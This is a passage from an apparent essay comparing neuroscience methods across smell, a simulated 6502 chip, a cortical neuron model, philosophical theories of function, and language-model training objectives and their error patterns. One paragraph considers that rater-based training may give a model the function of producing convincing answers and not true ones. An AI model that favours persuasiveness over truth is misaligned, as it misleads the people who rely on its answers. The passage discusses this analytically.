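Gerkin and Castro (2015), in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, found a separate, statistical problem. Bushdid and colleagues counted a type of mixture pair as distinguishable only when people's performance passed a significance test. Larger samples pass such tests more easily, so d shrinks with more subjects, even if they are no better at telling odors apart. With 7 subjects instead of 26, the same analysis would give about 4,500 odors, the smallest number the formula allows. With 135 similar subjects, it would count all 1.54 × 10<sup>29</sup> possible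 mixtures as distinct odors.

Gerkin and Castro also point out that the formula gives an upper limit on how many balls fit, but the original paper presented it as a lower limit. The estimate depends heavily on the number of odorants in the collection. If the experimenters had used 256 odorants and people had performed equally well, the estimate would have grown about a billionfold.

The two critiques show that the estimate of a trillion distinguishable odors depended on dimensions the experimenters chose, with no evidence that perception has the same ones. They don't show that people can't distinguish that many.

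Color, unlike smell, has agreed coordinates, and they make it possible to count how many colors people can tell apart. Testing every pair among a million colors would take about 500 billion comparisons, which is infeasible. But colors have an order. If light A looks redder than B, and B looks redder than C, then A looks redder than C. An experimenter therefore only has to compare neighbors, which takes roughly a million comparisons. This strongly supports the claim that knowing the low-dimensional variable is an enabling condition for counting what people perceive, but it doesn't show the same for explaining a circuit.

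### How many dimensions smell might have

Meister notes that human odor perception can have at most about 400 dimensions, one for each receptor type, but the true number could be much lower. The bacterium *E. coli* has five types of chemical receptor, but their signals converge on the concentration of one protein, which controls how the bacterium moves, so its perception in effect has one dimension. Meister suggests that it needs several receptors because a protein has to fit a molecule closely to detect it at low concentrations, and no single shape fits every molecule. Humans might likewise need 400 types to detect molecules, not to distinguish every combination.

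Some evidence suggests that smell has few dimensions. Mixtures of more than about 20 varied odorants tend to smell alike even when they share no components, which led Meister to suggest a dimensionality of around 20 or less. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (Mascart, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a panel chooses which words from a fixed list apply to each odor, the data lie near a curved surface of about six dimensions. The two estimates measure different things. The panel's ratings can't capture differences that the list has no words for, and the figure of six counts dimensions along the curved surface, not the linear dimensions needed to contain it.

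Meister proposed a more direct test. An experimenter would start from one mixture of 20 odorants, change the proportions slightly in 210 directions, and measure how large each change must be for people to notice it. If people were sensitive to only a few combinations of changes, those would be the dimensions of smell near that mixture.

### A learned map

In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to find the dimensions instead of looking for them by hand. The network takes a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as links, and predicts which odor words apply to it, such as "creamy" or "grassy". It learned from about 5,000 molecules in two databases of flavors and fragrances. The 256 numbers in its second-to-last layer serve as a molecule's coordinates on the map.

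For the test, Lee and colleagues chose 400 new odorants that differed from the training examples in structure or smell. They trained at least 15 people to rate odors on 55 words and took the panel's average as the correct answer. They dropped 77 molecules, mostly because the smell was weak or the sample was contaminated. For 53% of the remaining 323, the network came closer to the panel's average than the median panelist did. An older kind of model, trained on the same data but using standard chemical descriptors, did so for 41%.

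The network used only the structures, while the panelists could smell the samples. But the comparison favors a model built to predict an average, because each panelist's ratings also reflect personal differences in perception and vocabulary.

Lee and colleagues also assembled 41 sets of three molecules in which a pair with different structures smelled more alike than the pair with similar structures. The network identified the pair that smelled alike in 50% of the sets, about the same as guessing, and the older model did so in 19%. Similar structures therefore largely no longer misled the network, but it had not learned to predict the exceptions. It did worst on musk, a smell shared by at least five classes of molecule with different structures.

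Later research suggests that the map captures more than how perfumers describe odors. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* reports that the map predicts how receptors, neurons and whole animals respond to odors in nearly all the land species studied. *Shapley fields reveal mosaic chemotopic organization in the mouse olfactory bulb* used features from a network trained on human odor perception to analyze the responses of mouse glomeruli to 59 odorants. Eight of the ten main patterns it found each corresponded to a single chemical class.

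Mascart and colleagues compared six odor maps built in different ways. An open copy of Lee and colleagues' map shared about 21 dimensions with the map inside another network, which works from the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. Positions on one predicted positions on the other with a correlation of 0.85. Because both networks learned from databases of odor words, some of the agreement could come from those words.

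The map still does less for smell than wavelength and the three primary lights do for color. Lee and colleagues compare it to the Munsell system, which arranges colors by appearance, and not to the CIE system, which predicts the color a mixture of lights will produce. Their map covers single molecules and leaves out concentration. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) notes that such maps don't determine how to combine several molecules into a mixture. Most everyday smells are mixtures, and a rose gives off 275 components.

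The 256 coordinates also have no individual meaning. An experimenter can calculate where a molecule lies but can't change one coordinate while holding the others fixed, whereas Ewert could lengthen a cardboard strip without widening it.

### What biologists explained anyway

Biologists had no ordering of odors when they discovered the receptors, the rule that each cell carries one type, and the convergence of these cells on glomeruli. Such work has continued. NIH's *Scientists create detailed map of odor receptors* (2026) describes two studies that located more than 1,000 receptor types in the noses of mice. The studies found that cells with similar receptors form tight horizontal stripes, whereas biologists had thought that receptors were scattered at random within a few broad zones. The striped layout lines up with the one in the olfactory bulb. One team also found that the molecule retinoic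 acid helps set this layout as the animal develops.

These findings explain how the system is wired, but not what it computes. Lee and colleagues argue that neuroscientists could find the brain's maps of space, pitch and the visual field only because they already had a map of the outside world. The stripes don't contradict this, because they show where each receptor lies but not which property of odors changes from one stripe to the next. *Wider Than the Sky* similarly argues that the orderly wiring of glomeruli has encouraged researchers to expect an orderly map of odors.

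Parts of smell do have a simple variable. *Olfactory Receptor Responses to Pure Odorants in Drosophila melanogaster* describes fruit fly receptors tuned to very few substances. One detects geosmin, which repels flies, and another detects a pheromone. The variable for each is the amount of one substance, so researchers can say what the receptor's activity represents. In *E. coli*, the simple variable is inside the cell, which combines the signals from all five receptors into one number, even though no scale places the amino acids it senses relative to one another. A bottom-up explanation may therefore need a simple variable somewhere in the system, but not necessarily in the input.

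For human smell, nobody has such a variable, and nobody can yet explain how a pattern across 400 receptor types becomes the smell of a rose. But other differences from vision could account for much of this gap:

- More than 75% of working human odorant receptors still lack a confirmed odorant, according to *Extra-nasal odorant receptors*. Researchers know what all three kinds of cone respond to.
- Odors are hard to control. Lee and colleagues analyzed 50 of their samples, chosen partly because they suspected impurities, and found that in 15 of them a contaminant caused the smell.
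- Experimenters have to mix vapors, switch valves, flush tubes and wait for smells to clear, whereas a screen can show a new image many times a second.

Color is also the easiest part of vision to compare with smell. Meister thinks pattern vision is a better match, because it too has many receptors and no short list of dimensions. Vision also becomes hard to explain where researchers lack agreed stimulus coordinates, as the poor predictions for V4 showed. Comparing V4 with earlier visual areas gives better evidence than comparing smell with color, because the sense and much of the equipment stay the same. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the coordinates, because V4 is also further from the eye.

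Experiments in mice could separate the problem of controlling smell stimuli from the problem of having no agreed coordinates for them. Meister suggests engineering mice so that light activates their glomeruli. An experimenter could then produce any pattern of receptor activity within milliseconds, including patterns that no real odor causes. Experimenters would no longer have to deal with the contaminants and valves involved in delivering odors, but they would still have more than 1,000 glomerular signals to vary and no list of the combinations that matter. If explanations of smell then came quickly, poor control would have been the main obstacle.

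## Simulated tests: a microprocessor and a cortical neuron

In a computer simulation, researchers can set every input and record or disable any part, which is the kind of control that engineered mice would give them over smell. If engineers designed the simulated system, researchers can also check their conclusions against the design. Two simulation studies, one of a computer chip and one of a neuron in a rat's cortex, help separate the value of this control from the value of a single evolved function.

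### A chip running three games

The MOS 6502 microprocessor powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how the chip's transistors, which are electrically controlled switches, connect. The chip has 3,510 transistors, not counting about 1,000 that only hold wires at a default voltage.

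Jonas and Kording used this reconstruction to simulate the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each. They treated the games as three behaviors and counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on.

Electrical engineers already know how such a chip works. It repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to an arithmetic unit that adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead to a description like this.

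For the lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors:

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| One game failed | 186 |

The chip's transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some are specialized for Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons that were each necessary for only one behavior might similarly conclude that they were specialized for it.

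### How a transistor can look specialized

*The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013) uses the same reconstruction to explain a small circuit that shows how this happens. The chip stores a signed number in eight bits, so the number must be between −128 and 127. If a sum falls outside that range, the circuit sets an overflow flag that a program can check. The circuit has three inputs: the top bit of each number, which shows whether the number is negative, and the carry into the top position. A sum overflows if neither number is negative and a carry arrives, or if both are negative and no carry arrives.

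The circuit includes a gate with two transistors in series between its output and ground. The first turns on if the first number is negative, and the second turns on if the second number is negative. The output drops to 0 only when both transistors are on.

If a lesion forces the first transistor to stay on, the output drops whenever the second number is negative. The flag is then wrong for only one of the eight combinations of the three inputs, when only the second number is negative and no carry arrives. The damaged chip would report an overflow for 5 + (−100) but not for 100 + (−5).

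This error would not affect a game that never does such a sum or never checks the flag afterward. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games to do both before its first frame, the transistor would count as a Donkey Kong transistor in the lesion study, though a fourth game might need it too. The gate also feeds other parts of the arithmetic unit, so a real lesion could cause further errors, but these would likewise depend on which numbers a program used.

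The 1,565 lesions with no effect are also hard to interpret, because Jonas and Kording tested only whether the games started. Some of those transistors may matter later in play.

The other methods had similar problems. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting it. They also tested whether past activity in one region helped predict activity in another. The test correctly detected that the chip's registers, its small internal stores, influence the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

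Jonas and Kording then reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They could recognize the matches because they already had a list of 25 signals with known purposes.

### One operation at a time

Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had performed the same math operation at every step. They would also have liked to control exactly which code was running during each lesion. They did not run such programs, so the suggestion is untested.

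This is plausible because a game constantly mixes adding, comparing and storing, and a lesion that disrupts any of these can stop it. If a program only added, a lesion could stop it only by damaging transistors needed for adding or for running any program. The experimenter could identify the second group with a program that did no adding. To study the overflow circuit, the experimenter could choose sums that produced all eight combinations of its inputs, which are its entire stimulus space.

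NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/6502 all 256 Opcodes* describes tests that the programmer Michael Steil wrote for a simulation of the 6502 microprocessor. The tests run all kinds of instructions and measure how long each takes, which memory it uses and what it does to the registers. Testing every instruction code takes about three minutes. The tests show what each instruction does, but not which transistors do it.

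*Internals of BRK/IRQ/NMI/RESET on a MOS 6502* follows the simulated chip, cycle by cycle, through a reset. The chip makes three apparently pointless reads from the stack, an area of memory where it saves its place when something interrupts a program. These reads occur because a reset reuses the steps for handling interruptions, which normally save three bytes to the stack. During a reset, the chip reads instead of writing and discards the result. The same sequence serves four kinds of event, but the experimenter could still explain it because they could trigger one event at a time.

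The 6502 has no evolved function, and its engineers built it to run any program. If researchers can still explain it by running simple programs, premise 3 of the argument is too strong, and the experimenter's control may matter more than the system's having one function. The chip doesn't remove function from the argument completely, because its designers gave most modules a definite job. An adder, for example, has a single function even though the chip as a whole does not.

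The chip's inputs are also unusually convenient, because its instruction codes list every operation a programmer can request, and each code determines what the chip does next. With a language model, a researcher chooses only the input text, so a model asked repeatedly to add the same two numbers may also be doing other things.

Isolating an operation can also hide how it works. In *uops.info*, Abel and Reineke (2018) studied Intel processors, which split instructions into smaller operations and send them to execution units through six or eight ports. Intel does not fully document which operations can use which ports. Suppose an instruction runs repeatedly by itself, and the chip's counters show one operation at port 0 and one at port 5. Each operation might require its own port, or both might be able to use either port.

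To find out which ports an instruction's two operations can use, Abel and Reineke run the instruction alongside many others that can use only port 0. An operation that requires port 0 still goes there, but if both operations are flexible, they move to port 5. An experimenter therefore needs to control what else the system is doing as well as the operation of interest.

This method characterizes instructions on chips whose transistors would be very hard to explain one by one. Even with control over the input, a large chip is still hard to understand. *The 6502 microprocessor chip* says that trying to understand a modern processor with over 2.5 billion transistors would be "almost hopeless".

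### Was control what was missing?

Krakauer and colleagues offer a different diagnosis, arguing that ten seconds of a game with no player is not behavior. An engineer copying the machine would first study the game, including the positions and shapes on the screen, the scores and the responses to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces them. Krakauer and colleagues think even a recording of every transistor during a full game would reveal little without a hypothesis to test.

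That advice works better for studying how an owl locates a mouse than for studying a general-purpose chip. The chip's adder helps update the score, move the characters and respond to the joystick, so it would be easier to identify by running a program that only adds than by studying the game.

Others blame a lack of theory. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines researchers studying a computer with brain scanners, electrodes and hammer blows. They learn which parts are active or necessary for various tasks, but not how the computer works. Brown concludes that neuroscience needs a shared theory of how its elements combine to compute. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) says that the 6502 study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what, and that current methods for interpreting AI repeat the mistake. Jonas and Kording partly agree, saying that they could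 have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

The successful explanation of the overflow circuit relied on the wiring, a known formula and a short list of inputs all at once, so it does not settle the dispute. Researchers could separate the effects of these factors by giving one team custom programs but no knowledge of computer design, and another team the design principles but only recordings of games.

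### A cortical neuron reduced to three features

Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, tried a narrower input on a much messier system, the main output neurons of the rat barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. Each neuron receives input from thousands of others at synapses, or connection points, spread across its long branches.

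The researchers built seven detailed models of these neurons from five reconstructed cell shapes and placed each model at 81 locations in a simulated barrel cortex. They based the input on recordings made from anesthetized rats while an experimenter moved one whisker at a time. They then searched for a short rule that predicts when the simulated neuron fires.

They grouped the active synapses by how recently they had been active, how far they were from the cell body and whether they excited or inhibited the neuron. An optimization procedure then found the weights that best predicted spikes. The resulting rule has two steps:

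drive = sum over active synapses of (weight for distance × weight for timing)

probability of a spike = f(drive − penalty for a recent spike)

The function f rises as the drive increases, and inhibitory synapses lower the drive. The three features are therefore where the inputs arrive, when they arrive and how recently the neuron fired. Synapses more than about 500 micrometers from the cell body had little effect. Excitatory inputs had the most effect about 4 ms after they arrived, and inhibitory inputs about 9 ms after.

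In the first model, the rule correctly predicted whether the neuron would fire within 25 ms of the whisker's movement in 96.7% of trials, the best result of the seven. The average was 90.9% and the lowest was 85.0%. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how often each neuron fired, because always guessing the more common outcome would also be right some of the time. Another measure avoids this problem by giving the chance that the rule scores a random case with a spike higher than a random case without one. At the peak of the response, the median was 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5.

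The rule's simplicity is surprising because the simulated branches often produced their own electrical events. In one model, calcium spikes occurred at the main branching point in 18% of trials. The rule was right in 86% of those trials and 90% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

These scores measure how well the rule predicts the simulation, not a living neuron. The comparison with rats was looser, with a correlation of 0.77 between the average responses to nine whiskers in the reduced models and in the animals.

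*An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* (Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test, which the detailed simulations passed. The simulations predicted that silencing certain deep-layer cells in one column of the barrel cortex would stop the output neurons from responding to the matching whisker. When the researchers used a drug to silence those cells in living rats, the output neurons stopped responding to that whisker.

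### Accuracy, interpretability and generality

Bast and colleagues accept a trade-off among accuracy, interpretability and generality. They gave up generality to get a rule that was accurate and simple enough to understand. Other researchers chose generality instead and imitated a single neuron of this kind across a wide range of inputs, but they needed a seven-layer artificial network.

The trade-off applies to systems that behave simply in each situation but differently from one situation to the next. Bast and colleagues expect cortical neurons to behave this way, and they propose deriving a separate rule for each condition. The trade-off doesn't apply to a logic gate, whose rule is short, exact and valid for every input.

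Their rule applies to whiskers that someone else moves while the rat is unconscious. These neurons fire in rapid bursts more often in awake rats, including when the rats explore with their whiskers. The rule can't account for bursts, so a rule for active whisking would probably need more features. Even the detailed simulations didn't predict bursts until the group added data on where fibers from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, connect to the neurons' branches.

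Active touch can also change which variable best predicts a neuron's activity. Campagner, Evans and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of primary somatosensory neuron activity during active tactile exploration*, recorded from awake mice exploring a pole with their whiskers. The rotational forces on a whisker predicted its sensory neurons' activity well, but the whisker's angle predicted it poorly. These neurons carry signals toward the brain, so the result does not show which features would be needed to predict a cortical neuron's activity.

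The cortical neurons receive input from nearly every cell type in the barrel cortex and send output to several other brain areas, so they probably don't serve one function. Narrowing the experimental conditions still made them simple to describe. As with the chip, this suggests that controlling the conditions can partly make up for the lack of a single function, but the resulting explanation may hold only under those conditions. The same may be true of language-model circuits found on narrow prompts.

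### What a known answer can test

Testing a method on a system with a known design can show that the method misleads, as it did with the tuned transistors. But failure on the chip is weaker evidence that a method will fail on a brain. Neurons typically have thousands of times more inputs than a transistor, work in parallel and evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Jonas and Kording mention these differences but see little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains. Ewert's work on toads is one reason for more optimism, since lesions and tuning curves helped once he had isolated a behavior and found the variables that controlled it.

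Although the researchers wrote every equation in the simulated neuron, they still had to search for the rule that summarized its behavior. They could test the rule against the simulation as often as they liked, but only experiments on rats could show whether the simulation was right.

Researchers also have to search for explanations of language models, because no design document describes what each part is for. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that scientists usually validate a method on data whose correct explanation they know, and raises the question of how to verify its success on networks with no known explanation. One option is to predict the effect of an intervention before making it, as the barrel cortex group did. Researchers can run such a test directly on a language model, without first building a simulation of it.

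## What counts as a function in evolution and in training

The microprocessor and the cortical neuron suggest that researchers who control the conditions do not need the system to serve a single function. Neither case shows how much a single evolved function helped researchers explain the animals they succeeded with. Premise 3 assumes that a circuit such as the toad's has one function and that biologists can identify it. Philosophers of biology have disputed both assumptions for decades, often using frogs and toads as examples.

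### Functions as selected effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the dominant account, this is because pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, which is why animals have hearts today. The noise was a by-product that made no difference to survival or reproduction. On this account, a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect for which natural selection favored traits of its type. The philosopher Karen Neander published an influential definition along these lines in 1991, which is quoted in full in the encyclopedia entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

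This account allows for malfunction. A damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because ancestral hearts were selected for pumping. Functions can also change. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but their flippers are no longer for flying, so some philosophers define function by recent selection only.

A competing account defines a part's function as its contribution to whatever activity of the whole system a researcher chooses to analyze, regardless of the part's history. Under this definition, a transistor or a unit in a language model has a function if it contributes to the chosen activity. Premise 3 would then not distinguish owls from language models, so the argument needs the historical account.

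### Worm, prey or food

When a worm-like strip crosses a toad's visual field, the T5.2 cells that Ewert studied fire and the toad turns to catch it. The firing might signal that something elongated is moving lengthwise, that prey is present, or that food is present, and which of these it signals determines when the toad is mistaken. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) describes a distasteful red earthworm that toads nevertheless try to catch. The firing is an error in this case if it signals prey, but not if it signals an elongated thing moving lengthwise.

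Natural selection alone may not determine which of a trait's effects is its function, because it can favor a trait for several effects, each leading to the next. Neander illustrated this with antelopes whose altered hemoglobin takes up more oxygen. The extra oxygen lets them graze on higher ground, where they eat better, stay healthier and leave more offspring. Selection favored the altered hemoglobin for all of these effects, so each is a candidate for its function.

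Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, arranges the possible meanings of a frog's prey signal in a chain. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food. The signal is correct more often if it means "small, dark, moving thing", but a correct signal is worth more to the frog if it means "food". Evolutionary history gives no reason to prefer either meaning.

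Neander answers that natural selection can favor a circuit only for a sensitivity the circuit has. A toad's visual system responds to an object's shape and movement but cannot respond to its nutritional value. Selection therefore favored T5.2 cells for responding to worm-like things, and that is what they signal. This fits Ewert's explanation of the circuit, which accounts for the response to any worm-like object, edible or not.

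The main objection is that the same reasoning also implies that the cells signal the pattern of light on the toad's retina, because the circuit is sensitive to that too. Nobody wants to say this. To avoid this conclusion, Neander adds the condition that selection favored responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. Bergman reports that many philosophers think this repair fails.

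Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, looks instead at the system that uses the signal, which in a frog is the machinery that snaps at prey. Snapping helped ancestral frogs survive only when food was there, so on her account the signal means "food". It doesn't mean the light on the retina, because the light itself didn't nourish the frogs.

The trouble with Millikan's answer is that many other things also had to be true, such as the fly being free of dangerous infections and no crow waiting to eat the frog. Neander made the same objection using male hoverflies, which chase females. A chase could produce offspring only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, so on Millikan's view a male would be in error whenever he chased an infertile female. Millikan replies that a signal can't mean something the sensory system has no way to detect, but her critics doubt that this excludes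 enough. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that Millikan's approach can rule out the light on the eye as the signal's meaning but can't choose among the properties of a single insect, such as being small, nutritious or a mosquito.

Collier would keep both contents for the toad, "worm-like" because it explains how the visual circuit works and "prey" because it explains why snapping is an appropriate response. Bergman suggests that there may be no single correct answer, just as there is no exact number of hairs that separates bald from not bald. As evidence, he points out that experts disagree even about what a correct answer would look like.

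Knowing that toads hunt small animals was enough for Ewert to choose a behavior to count and objects to test. His cardboard strips then separated properties that usually occur together in prey, since a strip could be shaped like a worm without being food. The evolved function was only a rough guide to the experiment, and the precision came from controlling the stimulus.

### Leftovers and second uses

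A rough guide can mislead biologists who assume that every trait has its own purpose. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their colleagues of dividing organisms into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each. When a trait fell short of the ideal, these colleagues blamed trade-offs among competing demands. Because they counted even imperfections as products of adaptation, their approach was hard to refute with observations.

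Spandrels are the tapering spaces left over where rounded arches support a dome. The mosaics in St. Mark's in Venice fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin thought that many biological traits were similar leftovers and that biologists should pay more attention to the constraints on how bodies develop.

Neuroscientists are also tempted to infer a purpose when a recorded cell responds to something that would be useful to the animal. The transistors required for only one video game show how easily a part can seem to have its own purpose.

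Evolution also puts old structures to new uses. Humans walk upright on a spine that evolved for life on four legs, which may be one reason back pain is common. A researcher who considered only walking upright would find the spine's design puzzling. A single system can also serve several functions at once. Weakly electric fish, for example, use their electric sense for both hunting and communication, and experimenters had to learn to test the two separately. Premise 3 is therefore too strict even for one of the best-explained animals. Experimenters instead needed a way to study one function at a time.

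### An objective that developers wrote down

Biologists have to infer which effects natural selection favored in the past. The developers of a language model know its first training objective exactly, because they wrote it as a formula. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard version, which training makes as small as possible:

loss = − sum over all tokens of log p(token | the tokens before it)

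Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If p is 0.5, it adds about 0.7, and if p is 0.01, it adds about 4.6.

Training resembles natural selection closely enough for the historical account of function to apply. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that the function of a pattern of weights is its role in reducing the loss during training. On this account, patterns of weights have functions in much the same sense as hearts do, but the indeterminacy problem also applies. Every useful part of the model reduces the loss, just as every adaptation improves fitness, so "reduces the loss" does not distinguish one part from another. If a feature responds to passages about legal disputes, training could have favored it for tracking disputes, formal vocabulary or the layout of court documents, because these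 tend to occur together in text.

The formula covers all the training text and doesn't specify any internal variable. A researcher can derive such a variable only by knowing how the text was produced. For example, a network that learns to predict flips of coins, each with an unknown bias, needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, because the order of the flips doesn't matter. A summary that keeps everything in the past that helps with prediction is called a predictive sufficient statistic. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2025) shows that networks trained on next-token prediction encode such statistics, and identifies several kinds of data for which researchers can work out what the statistic is. The statistic is hard to identify for realistic text, so the researchers tested something narrower and found that large language models encode the mixture of topics in a document.

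Board games are another case where the source of the data is known. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss a network trained only on written records of Othello moves. Knowing which moves are legal helps in predicting the next move, and legality depends on the state of the board. Researchers found evidence that the network represents the board, although the training data never showed it one. They could use the training objective to work out what to look for because they also knew the rules of the game, much as Jeffress knew the geometry of sound reaching two ears.

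### What later training adds

Developers go on to train most models on other objectives, which can change what a model is for. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare this with the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. They conclude that it became a toy because the manufacturer started selling it as one and changed the product to suit, for example by adding colors. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and people also use it as a lubricant. There is little evidence that its maker has reformulated it for that use, so they conclude that it is still a water displacer. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers adjust the weights to make the models better at answering questions and giving advice.

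Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that training on human rankings gives a language model the function of producing true statements, so a false one counts as a failure. During the first stage of training, the model succeeds by predicting the text, even if the text is false. Later, human raters rank its answers, often partly for truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers use its scores to train the language model.

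The toad's problem also arises here. Training favored answers that the second model scored highly. Many of these were true, but raters also found them convincing. The training history alone does not establish whether the model's function is to be truthful or convincing, and the difference matters whenever raters are wrong.

The later objectives are also much less explicit than the formula for predicting tokens. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) presents a method for inferring them. A language model reads how another model's answers changed during training and proposes objectives, such as giving more specific details, that would explain the changes. Researchers who need such a method are more like biologists, who know the outcome of selection and have to work out what it favored.

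These objectives also affect a model's internal activity. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares three small networks with identical architectures, one trained on prediction, one on feedback and one on both. In the second layer, the representations of the network trained on both had a similarity of 0.54 to the feedback network's and 0.27 to the prediction network's. The difference was smaller in the first layer, at 0.36 and 0.30. In these networks, the prediction objective alone would have been a poor guide to what the combined training produced. Commercial models are far larger, and prediction makes up a much larger share of their training.

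### Predicting mistakes from the objective

If an objective can serve as an evolved function, researchers should be able to use it to predict behavior they haven't yet observed. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Embers of autoregression*. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it, and the "embers" are traces of that training in tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. They compare these traces to the back pain that comes from walking upright.

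Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. When a model looks for the most probable output given some input, it is in effect looking for the output that maximizes:

P(input | output) × P(output)

One of their tasks was to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. Only one output fits the input, so P(input | output) should be zero for all the others and P(output) should not matter. But a network's estimates are never perfect. Suppose the correct sentence says that names were "chanted" for security reasons, and the model's estimate of P(input | output) is ten times higher for it than for the same sentence with "changed". If the "changed" sentence is 50 times more probable as ordinary English, the product of the two probabilities is five times higher for the wrong answer. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake.

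McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, and more accurate on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They expected the probability of the input to matter less, because networks usually handle new examples of a familiar task well.

They set 11 tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplication and recalling birthdays, for five models: GPT-4, its smaller relative GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Most conditions had 100 examples. For tasks that used sentences, the probable ones came from a news service. The researchers made less probable versions by replacing words and then shuffling them, which produced sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" These are some of GPT-4's results:

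| What varied | Task | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding the 13-place cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Swapping "a", "an" and "the" with the word before | 83% | 2% |
| Task | Translating English into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Input | Encoding text in the 13-place cipher | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 decoded ciphers much more accurately when their shifts were common in web text. In one large collection, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these shifts and fewer than 3% of the messages with any other. When it failed, it often produced a familiar quotation, such as "To be or not to be" for a message about a university professor.

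The input's probability had little or no effect on most tasks, as predicted. The exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, where it had a large effect in every model. McCoy and colleagues' reasoning also accounts for this, because a model can't work out a birthday from a name and must have seen it in training. This pattern is better evidence for their approach than any single drop in accuracy, because someone who only vaguely expected rare things to be hard would not have predicted it.

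The results are weaker evidence about next-word prediction in particular. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text could be sensitive to the probability of its answers, and that any system that learns statistically could do worse on rare tasks. Next-word prediction also doesn't explain why Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts that GPT-4 could not, since both models were trained on it. McCoy and colleagues cite Gould and Lewontin's paper as a caution and don't expect a model's goal to explain all of its properties.

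### Reasoning models and newer tests

OpenAI trained o1 to reason through problems before answering, which made it a useful test. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

o1 handled rare tasks much better than earlier models did. It was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words and 100% accurate with first letters. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter version, and differences in accuracy reappeared when the researchers made other tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full analysis of a system has to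 consider every kind of optimization its developers applied to it.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that has a model work out a strategy for a type of task and then includes the strategy in the prompt. On shift ciphers, accuracy improved most for uncommon shifts. The researchers suggest the strategies helped by spelling out what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, a written procedure can partly make up for a lack of examples in training.

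*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) isolates the P(output) part of the reasoning by giving Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asking which shift produced them. All 26 possible answers, including no shift, are equally plausible, so any stable preference must come from the model. Ewert had this kind of control over the input when he used cardboard shapes.

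These figures don't show what current models can do, especially when they can run code, which makes a shift cipher easy. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends describing the whole deployed system, including its tools, as well as the objective. Its example is GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the objective, because the databases were not part of the training.

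### Which behaviors an objective explains

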